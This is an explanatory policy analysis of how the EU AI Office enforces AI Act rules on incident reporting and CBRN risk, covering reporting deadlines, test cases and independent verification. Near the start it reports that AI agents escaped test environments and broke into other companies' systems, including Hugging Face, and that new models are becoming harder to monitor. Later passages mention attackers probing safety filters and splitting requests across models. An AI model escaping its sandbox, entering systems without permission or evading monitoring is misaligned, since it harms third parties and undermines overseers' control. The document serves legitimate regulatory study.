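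On 6 November, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

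These November questions concerned the companies' own systems acting without permission, not customers planning attacks. The August questions may have touched on CBRN risk indirectly. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55, and outside evaluation and monitoring are part of managing CBRN risk. But as far as is known, neither the Commission nor any recipient has said that a question specifically addressed CBRN risk.

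Virkkunen's remarks in an interview reported by dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) suggest a reason. She said the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity and described the use of powerful models to develop biological weapons as a more serious danger for the future. It made sense to start with cyber incidents, since they had already happened. But CBRN risk is also a present concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI already apply the safeguards meant for their lower chemical and biological thresholds. The Office already had good reason to ask how well those safeguards work.

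Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Some news outlets therefore overstated the requests by calling them an investigation. As of early December, there was still no public sign of a fine, an evaluation under Article 92 or formal proceedings against a model provider.

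The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only once a model is on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The same dispute could arise over CBRN if, for example, an employee used an unreleased model to plan an attack. On the official's view, the Act would apply once the attack affected the Union. A provider could reply that a model not yet on the market does not meet the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

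### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", so the Office doesn't have to rely only on its own requests for information. As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

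Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

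The Act sets no number of days for reporting incidents with models. Commitment 9 of the Code does, and the time runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
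| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. To report an incident, it needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model contributed. The Code also has signatories look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports.

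### Three test cases

Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot's help to release a toxic substance that kills several people. The provider must report the incident because the model's help led indirectly to the deaths. If the attack takes place on 1 March and the police tell the provider on 20 March that the attacker used its model, a provider that has signed the Code has until 30 March to send the first report. One that hasn't signed has no fixed deadline but must still report without undue delay.

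It is less clear how much the model must have contributed. An attacker might have used it only to translate an email to a supplier, or to get information that was also available in a library. Seghir and van den Broek explain that an indirect causal link is enough under the Commission's draft guidance on incidents with high-risk systems, for example if an AI system's output nudges someone towards a harmful decision. That guidance doesn't govern systemic-risk models, but the same definition of a serious incident applies to them. Real technical help with the attack would almost certainly count, but translating the email probably wouldn't.

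An attacker might also use several models and ask each for one harmless-looking part of the plan. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes each incident. Its main concern is interacting AI agents, but the problem is similar when a person combines the answers. Each provider might see too little to suspect that its model was involved, so the Office would need the police to connect the conversations. If the attacker used a downloaded model, the provider would have no conversations to search.

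Suppose the police arrest an attacker the day before a planned attack, with the chatbot's instructions on his laptop. Nobody has died, and neither property nor the environment has suffered serious harm. On the wording of Article 3(49), this is normally not a serious incident, so the provider doesn't have to report it. That would change if, for instance, the preparations had injured someone.

If the instructions show that a signatory's safeguards failed, the signatory might still have to tell the Office by updating its Model Report. A provider that hasn't signed the Code wouldn't have to volunteer this information.

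This is a serious gap for CBRN because such attacks are rare and the Office can't wait for several of them before learning which safeguards fail. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that incident reports should reveal where a provider's evaluations fell short. A foiled plot would reveal this without anyone dying. EU aviation law is broader and requires airlines and pilots to report events that could endanger an aircraft, including near-collisions, even if no one is hurt.

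If a provider's filter blocks a request for help with weapons, the provider doesn't have to report it as an incident, because the request caused no harm. This is a sensible general rule, since filters also block many harmless questions and the Office would learn little from reports of every blocked request.

If an attempt is persistent and credible, such as when someone with access to a laboratory tries fifty ways around the filter and describes whom he wants to kill, the police need to know more urgently than the AI Office does. Article 55 doesn't require the provider to tell the police. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life, but whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

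The gap would be easiest to close for foiled plots. The Code could require signatories to report cases where someone got substantial help with a CBRN attack, whether or not the attack took place. Signatories could still leave out individual blocked requests and give only totals in the Model Report. Providers would object to judging users' intentions, but they would have to report only cases where the police had found a plot or the conversations left little doubt.

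### Disagreement over the Hugging Face report

The Hugging Face case shows that companies can disagree with their critics about reporting even after an incident causes real damage. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the Act required even this report.

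The disagreement is understandable given the Act's list of harms. A break-in at another company fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act has no such category, so a provider outside the Code could argue that the break-in caused no serious harm to property. A CBRN attack with casualties would fit the Act's list much better, but a foiled attack would fit it worse than the Hugging Face case did, so the warning about future incidents is especially relevant to CBRN.

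Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies decide how, when and what to report. Virkkunen's experience supports this. ECO quotes her as saying the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

### Can the Office check what providers say about CBRN?

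Some claims in a Model Report are much easier to check than others. In the invented example, the company's case depended on filters that stopped 80% of attackers from benefiting and on an assumption of 20 attempts. With access under Article 92, a small team could test whether 80% was realistic by spending a few weeks trying to get past the filters. It could also rerun a set of biology questions on a version of the model without safeguards.

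Checking uplift is harder because the Office can't run a trial like the eight-week laboratory one with novices for every new model, and even that trial couldn't rule out a dangerous effect. The Office can examine how the provider designed its own study, or ask for the raw results and reanalyse them. Neither the company nor the AI Office knows the number of attempts. Intelligence services may have better information but would seldom be able to share it.

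Secrecy makes enforcement especially hard for nuclear risk. If a government laboratory tests an American company's model with classified questions, national security law may let the company tell the AI Office only that the model passed. The Office would then have to trust the laboratory or arrange for a European government with the right expertise to run a separate test.

The Office would also have to protect what it receives. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered to let the Commission examine its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but when journalists asked the Commission in May 2026 how it would secure that access, its spokesperson gave no specifics. The same question applies to CBRN test results, because a collection of several companies' findings about where their models help attackers would be very valuable to a thief.

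Outside experts could supply some of the missing knowledge, but few people understand both weapons risks and language models, and many of those who do already work for AI companies. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contract that person or organisation has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an evaluator. Automatic disqualification would probably exclude some of the best-qualified testers, but evaluations would be less independent than they appeared if the Commission ignored these contracts.

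Shortly before enforcement began, the AI Office had fewer than half the safety staff that the Code's drafters had recommended. At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, but they may not all work on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For CBRN, total staff numbers matter less than having a few biologists, chemists and nuclear specialists who can read a company's tests and see what it left out.

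### Independent verification

In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to verify providers' claims. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with its other powers where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

In May, before it had enforcement powers, the AI Office depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder reports that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to its Mythos model. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access and fine companies that refuse. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts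 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's planned contract for technical help on CBRN could supply specialist tests.

Mätzler also lists new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The whistleblower tool could be especially useful for CBRN because outsiders can't see most of the evidence. An employee would know, for example, if the company had left its worst filter test result out of the Model Report.

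The Commission has also published guidance on who inside a company should be responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from 28 October, interprets Commitment 8 of the Code and includes a detailed checklist. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, under which a signatory must assign four responsibilities:

- Risk oversight could belong to a board committee that supervises how the company handles CBRN risk.
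- Risk ownership could belong to the executive who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.
- Support and monitoring could come from a risk team that helps this executive and tracks the results.
- Risk assurance could come from internal auditors who check whether the process works and don't report to that executive.

The checklist gives the AI Office specific things to ask for, such as the name of the person who approved a model's CBRN assessment and evidence that the auditors could challenge it. Companies would also be less likely to lose track of a worrying test result as it passes between departments. But a company could assign all four responsibilities perfectly and still have filters that stop half as many attackers as it believes. The report therefore does not address the problem raised in the open letter, which only independent testing can solve.

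The Commission had the legal power to do such testing by December 2026, but there was no public evidence that it had tested any model for CBRN risk under Article 92. Some governments wanted to go further. Hungary proposed placing external evaluators inside laboratories that develop advanced models, according to *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, UA.News' report on a ministers' meeting on 1 December. Evaluators on site could watch a company run its CBRN tests and see results it chose not to report, which the Office can't do by reading a Model Report.
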